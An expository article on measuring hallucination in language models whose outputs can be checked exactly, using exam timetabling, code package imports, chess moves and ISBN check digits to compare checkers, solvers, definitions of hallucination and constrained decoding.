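# Measuring hallucination in language models when outputs can be checked exactly

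## Language models, strict constraints and automatic checkers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write essays and emails, and also to produce text that must obey exact rules, such as computer programs, proofs, timetables, chess moves and the names of software packages. Fluent text that states something false is called hallucination, though researchers use the word in several senses. Counting hallucinations in ordinary prose is slow because someone has to find out whether each statement is true. When the text must obey exact rules, a short program can test every output. The share it rejects can serve as a hallucination rate, but the accuracy of that rate depends on how often the program makes mistakes and whether its rules match what the user wanted.

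### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an illustrative example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, where "the" now has 0.77, and the process repeats until the text ends. The model answers questions in the same way. The prompt is the start of the text, and an answer is a likely continuation because the training data contain many questions followed by answers.

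When a language model generates text, no step tests whether the output meets a constraint. Suppose a user asks for an exam timetable without clashes. The model has already put exam A in slot 1 and exam B in slot 2, and exam C shares students with both, so C must go in slot 3. Training may well have given "3" most of the probability, but if that probability is 0.95, one timetable in twenty will go wrong at this point and look just like the other nineteen. The list of clashes in the prompt only affects the probabilities. Nothing compares the finished timetable with that list unless a developer adds a separate program to do so.

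Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, advise against blaming hallucination on word-by-word generation, because their analysis covers any model fitted to the statistics of a body of text, in whatever order it produces the words. Their analysis also implies that producing valid text is, in one sense, harder than recognising it. For a model that has had only its first round of training, and leaving aside some correction terms, the error rate in producing text is at least twice the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to tell valid text from errors.

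Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often including checks, and this helps a good deal. However, the checks are themselves generated text, and a model that can check an answer does not always do so. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which twelve models received candidate assignments that broke the rules of a problem. When asked to check the assignments, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90 to 100% of them. When asked to use them, all twelve adopted 93 to 100%. Qwen3-32B rejected every assignment when checking, yet adopted all of them when asked to use them.

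### Outputs that have to be exactly right

An output is precision-critical if it is useless or harmful unless it meets strict formal constraints. A program that imports a package under an invented name will not run, however good the rest of the code is. A proof with one false step is invalid. A timetable that sends a student to two exams at the same hour fails at its main purpose. A single wrong digit in an engineering drawing, such as a 20.2 mm shaft specified for a 20.0 mm bore, means the parts will not fit together. A wrong sentence in the minutes of a meeting matters less, because the others are still usable. Whether an output is precision-critical also depends on its purpose. A registrar who only wants a rough timetable to start from can accept a clash or two.

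Such constraints usually come in sets, and the output must meet all of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", contains the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and uses no word longer than eight characters. A program tests each constraint and passes the essay only if every test succeeds. Under this scoring, a model that met each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of the time.

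### Four exams and three slots

A school has four exams, A, B, C and D, and three time slots. Two exams clash if some students take both. The clashing pairs are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. A schedule is valid if no two clashing exams share a slot.

Each exam can go into any of three slots, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible schedules. A, B and C clash with one another, so they need three different slots, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange that. D only has to avoid C's slot, so it has two choices each time. That leaves 6 × 2 = 12 valid schedules out of 81.

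Checking a schedule by hand means going through the four clashes:

| Clash | A in 1, B in 2, C in 3, D in 1 | A in 1, B in 2, C in 3, D in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | slots 1 and 2, pass | slots 1 and 2, pass |
| A–C | slots 1 and 3, pass | slots 1 and 3, pass |
| B–C | slots 2 and 3, pass | slots 2 and 3, pass |
| C–D | slots 3 and 1, pass | slots 3 and 3, fail |
| Verdict | valid | invalid |

The invalid schedule differs from the valid one in a single number, and a reader who skims it could easily miss the fault.

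Mathematicians call this problem graph colouring. In the standard definition, given in *Faster Exact Algorithms for 3- and 4-Coloring* (Yamano and Shibuya, 2026), a k-colouring assigns one of k colours to each vertex of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Here the exams are the vertices, the clashes are the edges and the slots are the colours. Researchers have tested language models on graph colouring for some years. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), an early study of models that criticise their own answers, used it because a colouring is very easy to verify and the problem is close to practical scheduling and allocation.

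### Checking and solving

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished output. For the exams, it makes four comparisons. A solver is a program that searches for a valid output or shows that none exists.

If the school loses a slot, leaving two, all 16 possible schedules have a clash. The checker correctly rejects any schedule it receives, but each rejection covers only that schedule, so fifteen rejections don't rule out the sixteenth. To show that no valid schedule exists, a solver has to rule out all 16. It can try them one at a time, or it can use the fact that A, B and C need three different slots and there are only two.

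That reason is a certificate, which is evidence that a solver issues with its answer and that a simpler program can check. Here the simpler program only has to confirm that A–B, A–C and B–C are on the list of clashes. A claim that the exams do fit needs no extra certificate, because the schedule itself is the evidence. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) uses a graph of this same shape, a triangle with a fourth vertex attached, as an example of a problem that two colours cannot solve. Nearly all the impossible problems in its tests have a similarly short certificate, a group of vertices that all clash with one another and outnumber the colours. The rest are impossible without containing such a group, just as five exams in a ring, each clashing only with its two neighbours, cannot fit into two slots even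 though no three of them all clash with one another.

Finding a valid schedule can also require undoing an earlier choice. With three slots again, if A goes in slot 1, D in slot 2 and B in slot 3, there is no conflict yet, but C clashes with all three exams and can't be placed unless one of them moves. Heyman and Zylberberg picked graph colouring partly because it requires this kind of backtracking.

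The gap between checking a schedule and finding one widens as the number of exams grows. A hundred exams have at most 4,950 pairs to compare, which takes a computer an instant, but there are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> ways to assign them to three slots. Yamano and Shibuya have a deterministic method whose running time grows roughly as 1.3204<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of vertices (here, exams). For a hundred exams that is about 10<sup>12</sup>, still far more than 4,950. Colouring with three or more colours is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which Lance Fortnow considers the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

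Solving may still be feasible in practice. In recent manuscripts, OpenAI and Anthropic claim to solve satisfiability, a related logic problem, in time that grows more slowly than any exponential. Yamano and Shibuya note that the claims are unverified and still under examination. If they are correct, similarly fast algorithms for colouring would follow. Fortnow points out that even if no fast general method exists, solvers may work well on the cases people care about. With two slots, a simple method works quickly at any size.

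Language models can attempt the same problems as a solver, but without its guarantees. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) asked reasoning models of that time to colour each of the 63 four-vertex graphs that have at least one edge, using only two colours. The two-slot exam problem is one of these. Five of the nine model settings made no mistakes in 630 attempts, and the worst two made seven each. Problems with eight vertices and four colours were harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, failed on more than 20% of the solvable ones when the prompt described friends choosing shirts. Almost every model's most common mistake was to call a solvable problem impossible, and the reasoning often included a clash that was not in the prompt. When the problems were worded mathematically, DeepSeek-R1 made 39 false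 claims of impossibility, 33 of which would have been correct if the invented clashes had been real.

### Kinds of checker

The exam checker applies the rules of the task directly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) does the same for Sudoku, where a puzzle may have several correct solutions.

A registry lookup tests whether a name is on an official list, for example whether a package a program imports exists in the public index for its programming language. A simulator runs an output step by step in a computer model of the task and reports any step the rules forbid. A chess program that tracks the board can check a list of moves this way.

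*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an answer grader as extracting the final answer from a model's text, putting it into a standard form and comparing it with an answer key. Some graders require an identical string. Others, such as the Math-Verify software that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses for mathematics, accept any equivalent expression. For code, that paper uses a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The program counts as correct if it passes every test.

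A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or models write proofs in a formal language. A small core called the kernel determines whether the assistant accepts a proof. The rest of the software helps with writing proofs, and the assistant is designed so that users have to trust only the kernel.

Researchers also use language models as judges, which is convenient where no fixed rule exists, but the judge can also hallucinate. When GPT-4 judged graph colourings in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), it typically picked two vertices of the same colour that no edge joined, claimed that they were connected, and concluded that the colouring was illegal. The term "checker" is best kept for programs with fixed rules.

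### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Programs with fixed rules make mistakes as well. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts an invalid output, and a false rejection when it rejects a valid one. Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as conditional probabilities, and with the letters a and r they are:

- a = P(checker accepts | output is invalid)
- r = P(checker rejects | output is valid)

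A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid output, and complete if it never rejects a valid one. Both properties concern every possible output, so finding no false acceptances in a sample supports soundness but cannot prove it.

If the programmer of the exam checker forgets the clash C–D, the program still accepts all 12 valid schedules, so it is complete. But it also accepts the 6 schedules in which A, B and C have different slots and D shares a slot with C, so it is unsound. If the programmer instead writes an answer grader with one valid schedule as its key, the program is sound because it never accepts an invalid schedule, but badly incomplete because it rejects 11 of the 12 valid ones.

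The rates depend on the model as well as the checker. If a model produced all 81 schedules equally often, the checker without C–D would accept 6 of the 69 invalid ones, so *a* would be about 9%. If the model's only mistake were to put D in C's slot, the same checker would accept every invalid schedule the model produced, so *a* would be 100%.

A checker may also return no verdict. Its coverage is the share of outputs on which it returns one. The exam checker can test a schedule, but it has nothing to test when a model answers that the problem is impossible. If 20 of 100 answers are of that kind, coverage is 80%, and the experiments with eight vertices suggest that many of the errors would be in the other 20%. Judging those answers requires a solver or a certificate. A solver may also fail to reach a verdict. One of the specialised programs in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026)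 returns a solution that it has checked, a proof that none exists, or the word UNKNOWN.

Formatting errors can also reduce coverage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* discards outputs that lack an answer in the required box. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* scores the whole response when the required tags are missing, which keeps coverage up but may include text that isn't part of the model's answer. Only 47% of responses from Gemini Pro, one of the fifteen models in the second paper, followed the tag format, so discarding untagged responses would have removed more than half of that model's data.

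## What counts as a hallucination when the output can be checked

Even a perfect checker can only show that an output broke a rule. Whether the output is a hallucination depends on the definition, and researchers' definitions differ on ordinary cases such as a multiplication error or a timetable clash.

### Sources, facts and training data

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, many researchers used the word for any fluent but false statement. These uses can conflict. If a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and the model answers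 that he is fictional and has no real address, the answer is true but contradicts its source.

Some definitions of hallucination are broad. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines it to include content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis, which would cover most of what a checker rejects.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an output with the information the model had. An output that contradicts the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that is inconsistent with the training data is an extrinsic hallucination. A false answer that agrees with the training data is a factual error but not a hallucination. For example, a model might write a program that imports a package found in many training documents but since deleted from the registry by its owner. A registry lookup would reject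 the program, but the import is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data.

Applying this definition requires knowing what the training data contain, which outsiders usually don't know. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models train on it. They generated 5,000 short questions from its pages and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and Llama-3.1-405B refused 57%. GPT-4o answered more of the questions correctly (53% against 32%), but it also answered more of them wrongly (about 43% against about 12%).

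### A definition built on a reference

Liu and colleagues argue that the older definitions share a structure and differ mainly in what they take as the truth. Their own definition has five parts:

- W, the reference world model, consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of interaction (such as instructions and logs), and rules that determine which combinations are admissible.
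- V, the view, is the part of W that is relevant to the input x and that the model is supposed to have access to.
- P, the conflict policy, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- C(y) is the set of separate factual claims that the output y expresses to the user.
- T, the truth function, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

The output y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if T labels at least one claim in C(y) false.

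In the exam problem, W contains the four exams, the three slots and the list of clashes. The view is the whole list, because the prompt includes it. P might be the rule that the list overrides anything the model has learned about exams elsewhere. If the model writes "A and D clash", T labels the claim false because that pair is not on the list, and the output is a hallucination. If the model writes "D is the hardest exam", T returns "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination.

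For a checkable output, W is the reference that determines what is true for the task, such as a package registry, a position on a chessboard, an answer key or a formal statement. A hallucination is then an output that states or implies something false about its reference. The formal definition covers claims that an output expresses, but Liu and colleagues also write of claims that it implies. In one of their examples, a web agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that only has buttons for confirming and cancelling. They count the click as a hallucination because it implies that the "Submit" button exists.

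They say they "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination" and use the word only for a wrong picture of the world. An agent that reads the page correctly has made a planning error if it chooses a poor action, and has failed to follow instructions if it ignores the user's goal. They also exclude incentive errors, where a model's training or prompt has pushed it to sound confident even though it may have detected its own uncertainty.

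The formal definition does not fully preserve these distinctions. It considers only claims in the output, so it counts a confident false statement whether the model held a false belief or was bluffing. It therefore includes incentive errors, which it should exclude. The definition is practical for work with a checker, which has access only to outputs. But the resulting rate measures false claims, some of which may not reflect false beliefs.

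### Hard cases

An import is an instruction, but it only makes sense if the package exists. A program that imports a nonexistent package therefore implies something false about the registry. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) also counts this as a hallucination, because it treats existing libraries, their functions and anything the user has supplied as facts. It excludes syntax errors, which it likens to errors of grammar. The import has to be checked against the right reference, though, because a name missing from the public registry may belong to a file in the user's own project.

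An illegal chess move is similar. If a model playing White opens by moving its bishop from c1 to g5, through the pawn on d2, the move falsely implies that the path is clear. A legal but losing move is a planning error, because it implies nothing false about the board. For example, after White opens with a pawn to f3 and Black replies with a pawn to e5, White may legally play a pawn to g4, which lets Black give checkmate with the queen. But if the user asked "What is the best move?", the answer "g4" would be a hallucination, because it implies the false claim that g4 is the best move.

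Multiplication errors are harder to classify. If a model writes that 37 × 48 = 1,766, when the product is 1,776, the claim is false and the formal definition makes it a hallucination. Yet the model may have every fact it needs and drop a ten while calculating, so it is odd to describe the error as a wrong picture of the world. Kalai and colleagues discuss a comparable case in which DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, although they attribute it to a model that is poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts correctly. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, likewise score wrong answers about the position after a hypothetical chess move as hallucinations. Researchers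 therefore often count failed computations as hallucinations, along with false beliefs.

The last case is the exam schedule that puts A in slot 1, B in slot 2, and both C and D in slot 3. If the model adds "There are no clashes", the output is a hallucination because that claim is false. Without that sentence, the output only proposes a slot for each of the four exams. The list of clashes can make a proposal such as "C in slot 3" a bad one, but it can't make it false.

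### Does an invalid schedule claim to be valid?

There is a good case that presenting a solution implies a claim that it is valid. Someone who asks for a schedule without clashes will assume that the one they receive has none, and the model has given no reason to think otherwise. The wording of the prompt can make the claim nearly explicit. In Heyman and Zylberberg's graph-colouring experiments, the prompt asks whether a colouring is possible, and tells the model to write "Impossible" if it is not and to present a plan if it is. A model that presents a plan has therefore answered "yes" and offered the plan as proof. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists "confident-but-invalid" colourings among the typical failures on this problem, alongside overlooked conflicts.

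The main objection is that this argument turns every unhedged wrong answer into a hallucination, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. If every output implies that it is correct, then a program with a missing bracket implies that its syntax is fine, and a losing move implies that it is a good one. There is also a practical problem. Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the evaluation, so two evaluators can report different rates for the same outputs. Suppose a model produces 100 schedules, 20 have clashes, and 5 of those 20 come with the sentence "There are no clashes". An evaluator who counts implied claims reports a hallucination rate of 20%, and one who counts only stated claims reports 5%.

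Whether a schedule given without comment implies that it meets the constraints seems to depend on the prompt. It does if the user lists the constraints, asks for a schedule that meets all of them and allows the model to say that it can't find one. A note such as "I have not checked this" cancels the implication. The implication is weaker if the model isn't allowed to say that it can't find a schedule, because it then has no other way to respond. The losing chess move still doesn't count as a hallucination, because the user asked only for a move, not a good one.

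An evaluator can also avoid the inference by requiring each answer to end with either "This schedule has no clashes" or "I am not sure", so that the claim is in the text. However, this requirement may change how the model answers.

### Hallucination as confident error

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. They reason that a reader who sees no sign of doubt has no cue to check the answer. This definition doesn't depend on implied claims, so the schedule with a clash is a hallucination with or without the extra sentence, and so is the wrong product.

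This is not yet the usual practice. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so. Liu and colleagues object that confidence is only part of the problem. An agent that overlooks a button may report uncertainty about how to proceed, which avoids a false claim, but it still can't complete the task.

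Kim and colleagues also propose a test for sorting errors. The evaluator repeats the question with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a semantic illusion, meaning the model could access the knowledge but did not use it reliably. If it never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty, which does not count as hallucination.

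They tried this on factual questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that about ten rewordings gave stable labels. Of the models' errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of errors that counted as hallucinations therefore fell from 98% to 68% for the same models and questions.

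The labels do not fully match the definition because they apply to a question, not to a single response. If the model first gives a confident wrong answer and expresses doubt only under another wording, the label is "expressed uncertainty". If it first says "I don't know" and gets the answer right under another wording, the label is "semantic illusion", which counts as a hallucination even though the original response made no false claim. An evaluator who wants a hallucination rate for the outputs users receive should classify those outputs directly and use the rewordings only to investigate the cause.

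### Errors and hallucinations in code

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) uses another definition, which separates code hallucinations from code errors. A code error is a defect in a grounded program, meaning one whose algorithm and libraries exist and whose task is solvable. A code hallucination introduces an entity, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold. The test is whether a perfect debugger could repair the program while keeping the libraries, algorithms and claims it relies on. A wrong boundary condition in a sorting program is an error because the debugger only has to correct the boundary. Importing torchtext.secure_tokenizers, a module that does not exist, is a hallucination because the debugger has to replace the import.

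Some cases are borderline between error and hallucination. A model may pick a function that exists but doesn't suit the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function does not have. They also mention a plausible but wrong constant as a possible form of hallucination, but it is hard to see how that differs from an ordinary wrong number.

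On a solvable task, a model could fail a test because of an error or a hallucination. Dasu and colleagues therefore wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. The exam problem with two slots is of this kind because no valid schedule exists. Each request comes with a short note on why it is impossible. Some ask for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name packages, flags or protocols that sound real but do not exist. A smaller group includes misspelled names of real packages and altered versions of classic problems. Another 91 requests are small edits of the impossible ones that make them solvable. They serve as controls to check whether a model simply refuses everything.

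One classification sorts code hallucinations by the kind of truth they violate, how they show up in the code and how the model behaves. A program meant to decide whether any other program will halt violates an absolute truth, because no such program can exist. An invented package violates a relative truth, because somebody could later publish a package under that name. This makes invented packages a security risk, since an attacker can register the name and wait for developers to install the package.

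The study tested 17 open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, once on each request. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and was given the note for each request, so the verdicts do not come from a checker with fixed rules. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers re-examined and resolved every disagreement before calculating it.

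Overall, 54% of responses to the impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were grounded answers that did not refuse, for instance ones that corrected a misspelled name. Rates for individual models ran from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. General caution can't explain the refusals, since the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests. Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but less so on invented names:

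| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The models up to 32 billion parameters ran with compressed weights and the larger ones did not, so these groups differ in more than size. The results may not carry over to the strongest closed models, which the study did not include.

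The wording of the request also affected the hallucination rate. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, and on 43% of those that began by saying the user was learning a language. They invented content for 94% of the nonexistent JavaScript packages, but only 14% of the misspelled names of real ones.

About two-thirds of the hallucinations had no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count these as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues' definition would exclude responses that express doubt, and excluding all of these would lower the overall rate from 54% to roughly 44%. The true effect is uncertain because the judge's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels in only 67% of cases.

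About 47% of the hallucinations would cause an error when a developer tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. Another 43% would compile and run, and a registry lookup would miss them because the only error was a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation.

The benchmark does not measure how often models make ordinary errors. The taxonomy has a label for such errors on solvable tasks, but the judge could choose only between hallucination, refusal and correct, so it could not separately label a grounded program with a bug.

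### What a rejection shows

The debugger test concerns code, but it extends to other outputs if we ask whether a repair could keep everything the output relies on. The table applies the three definitions to outputs that a checker would reject, assuming the model expresses no doubt. It leaves out the losing chess move because a legality checker would accept it.

| Rejected output | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
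|---|---|---|---|
| Import of a package that does not exist | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| Illegal chess move | hallucination, if the move implies that it is available | hallucination | unclear |
| 37 × 48 = 1,766 | hallucination | hallucination | error |
| Schedule with a clash | hallucination only if it implies that it is valid | hallucination | error, if a valid schedule exists |
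| The same schedule with "There are no clashes" | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

Under Kim and colleagues' definition, an output that the checker correctly rejects is a hallucination unless it expresses doubt. The other two definitions also require identifying what the output claims or relies on. A registry lookup does this automatically, because the missing name is the false claim, but a clash checker does not. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the evaluator would also have to compare the output with the prompt or the training data. The rejection may also be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted ones, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination or identify its cause.

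Finding the cause takes further evidence. Suppose a model puts C and D in the same slot. It may falsely believe that they do not clash, or it may have the right list and fail to apply it. A first step is to ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whether C and D clash. If it repeatedly answers no, that points to a false belief. If it answers yes, the information was available and the model probably failed to apply it.

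Searching the model's reasoning for invented clashes can also help. Heyman and Zylberberg found that, on the mathematically worded problems, most of DeepSeek-R1's false claims of impossibility would have been correct if its invented clashes had been real. This was true of only 17 of 143 such claims from Grok 3 Mini at its low effort setting, so the same wrong answer can evidently have different causes in different models. The method is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers did not search for clashes that the models had forgotten.

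Heyman and Zylberberg therefore ran a test that relies only on final answers. The models most often invented a clash between the last two items on the list, so the researchers built solvable problems in which those two items do not clash, but which would be impossible if they did. Almost every model had a higher error rate on these problems than on other solvable problems with the same number of clashes. This is stronger evidence that the invented clash causes the wrong answer, because the researchers predicted which problems would trigger it.

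Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues propose, takes little work when a program can check every answer, but the results need to be corrected for lucky guesses. With four exams and three slots, 12 of the 81 possible schedules are valid, so a model that assigned slots at random would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one valid schedule in ten attempts. The test would then usually label the model's failures semantic illusions, which would wrongly imply that it knew how to solve the problem. The risk is smaller for questions with many possible answers and only one correct one. For tasks like the exam schedule, the evaluator should compare the share of valid answers across the rewordings with the share that guessing would produce.

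## Plausible output and verifiably correct output

An output can look correct to a reader, with the right format and the right kind of content, and still contain an error that only a calculation or a lookup would reveal.

### Four requirements on a book number

Suppose a user asks a model for the International Standard Book Number (ISBN) of a particular book. A correct answer meets four requirements:

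1. It has thirteen digits.
2. Its last digit, the check digit, agrees with the other twelve.
3. A publisher has assigned the number to a real book.
4. That book is the one the user asked for.

The check digit is there to catch copying mistakes. To test 978-0-306-40615-7, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results:

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

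The check digit has to bring the total to a multiple of ten. Since 93 + 7 = 100, the number passes.

An ISBN given as an answer can meet one requirement and fail the next. The number 978-0-306-40615-3 has thirteen digits but the wrong check digit. The barcode on a packet of biscuits often has thirteen digits and a check digit that follows the same formula, but it does not belong to a book. A real ISBN may belong to a different book from the one the user asked about, or to the hardback instead of the paperback, because each edition has its own number.

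A correct check digit is weak evidence that a number is real. Only one final digit fits any given first twelve, so a model that picks the last digit at random passes one time in ten, and one that can calculate it passes every time, even if it invented the other twelve. The test catches any change to a single digit but misses some swaps of neighbouring digits. For example, swapping the 6 and 1 in 978-0-306-40615-7 gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which also passes because its weighted total, 83 + 7 = 90, is a multiple of 10.

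Each check requires more information than the last. The checker can count digits and test the check digit using only the answer, but it needs a register of books to determine whether the number is real. To check whether the book is the right one, it also needs information about what the user meant, which the prompt may not make clear. Kalai and colleagues exclude this kind of error from their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about cellphones.

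Invented references often fail these tests. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, the editors' guide lists invalid ISBN check digits and fake DOIs (the identifiers publishers give to papers) among the signs of AI-written text. Nature (2026) describes a citation that looked more convincing. Its title resembled that of a preprint that a researcher named Cabanac had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation listed Nature as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected that an AI had made up the citation.

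### Constraints between distant parts

The ISBN 978-0-306-40615-3 is invalid because its thirteen digits together fail the checksum. Each digit is acceptable on its own, so someone who reads the number piece by piece will not see the error. Similarly, "C in slot 3" and "D in slot 3" are each reasonable lines in an exam schedule, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, after both. If the two prompts are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the error rate is (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. Both endings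 are plausible after "out of", but the correct one depends on the first word of the sentence.

Current models can use the whole prompt, but they still have to work out how its parts combine. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests whether they can do this with Tseitin formulas, which are sets of small conditions that each require a certain sum to be odd or even. The conditions contradict each other only when all of them are taken together.

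In the small case of the exam problem with two slots, numbered 0 and 1, two exams are in different slots exactly when their slot numbers have an odd sum. The clashes A–B, A–C and B–C therefore require three odd sums, which together make an odd total. But that total counts each exam's slot number twice, so it must be even. A schedule can respect any two of these clashes, but not all three. The paper describes current models' lack of a reliable way to combine such conditions as a core weakness. Good syntax is a separate skill. Gemini 3.1 made only three minor parsing errors in 300 proofs, but a proof that parses can still be invalid.

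### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding enforces a format while a model is writing. A program converts the format into a grammar and, at each step, sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, leaving only valid tokens to sample from. If the format for an ISBN is thirteen digits, the program allows only digits and ends the number after the thirteenth. Every completed answer then has thirteen digits, but it may still have the wrong check digit or belong to no book.

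A more elaborate grammar could keep a running total and allow only the final digit that fits. Every answer would then pass the check-digit test, even if the other twelve digits were invented. The test would catch no invented numbers, compared with nine in ten if the model chose the last digit at random.

Constrained decoding can also rule out the correct answer. In the exam problem with two slots, the correct answer is "Impossible". If the format requires four slot numbers, that answer has a probability of zero, and the model has to produce a schedule with a clash. The format therefore needs a way to report that no solution exists.

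Even the guarantee of a valid format has limits in practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding for JSON, a common format for structured data. The developer describes the required fields and types in a schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that each provider supports only part of the standard schema language, and that constrained decoding could lower the share of valid outputs on complex schemas. The paper suggests that a model writing freely can skip a difficult field or leave it empty, and so get the rest right.

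### Well-formed outputs with wrong contents

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models each broke the schema on one to three tasks. Constrained decoding made every output follow the schema and also corrected some of the contents. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and both gave the right values once they had to write numbers.

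Other errors remained. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B only ever made the search call, and the schema allowed it to omit the email. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of the constrained decoders and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only whether the required parts of each call were present.

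When a model already gets the format right, enforcing a schema may not improve its accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models called the expected function with the expected arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested produced valid calls every time without a schema, and enforcing one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

Larger models also produce well-formed outputs with wrong contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their answers with a key. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its responses, but only 79.8% of its values matched the key, and about 47% of its responses matched completely. The best score for values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. The models received the scans and meetings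 as text, so these scores do not measure their ability to process images or audio.

Some of these mismatches are real errors. In one example, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". But a model also gets no credit for a value if it answers "United States" instead of "American" or lists the right items in the wrong order, so the scores probably overstate the share of wrong values. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and the same models may score higher with reasoning on.

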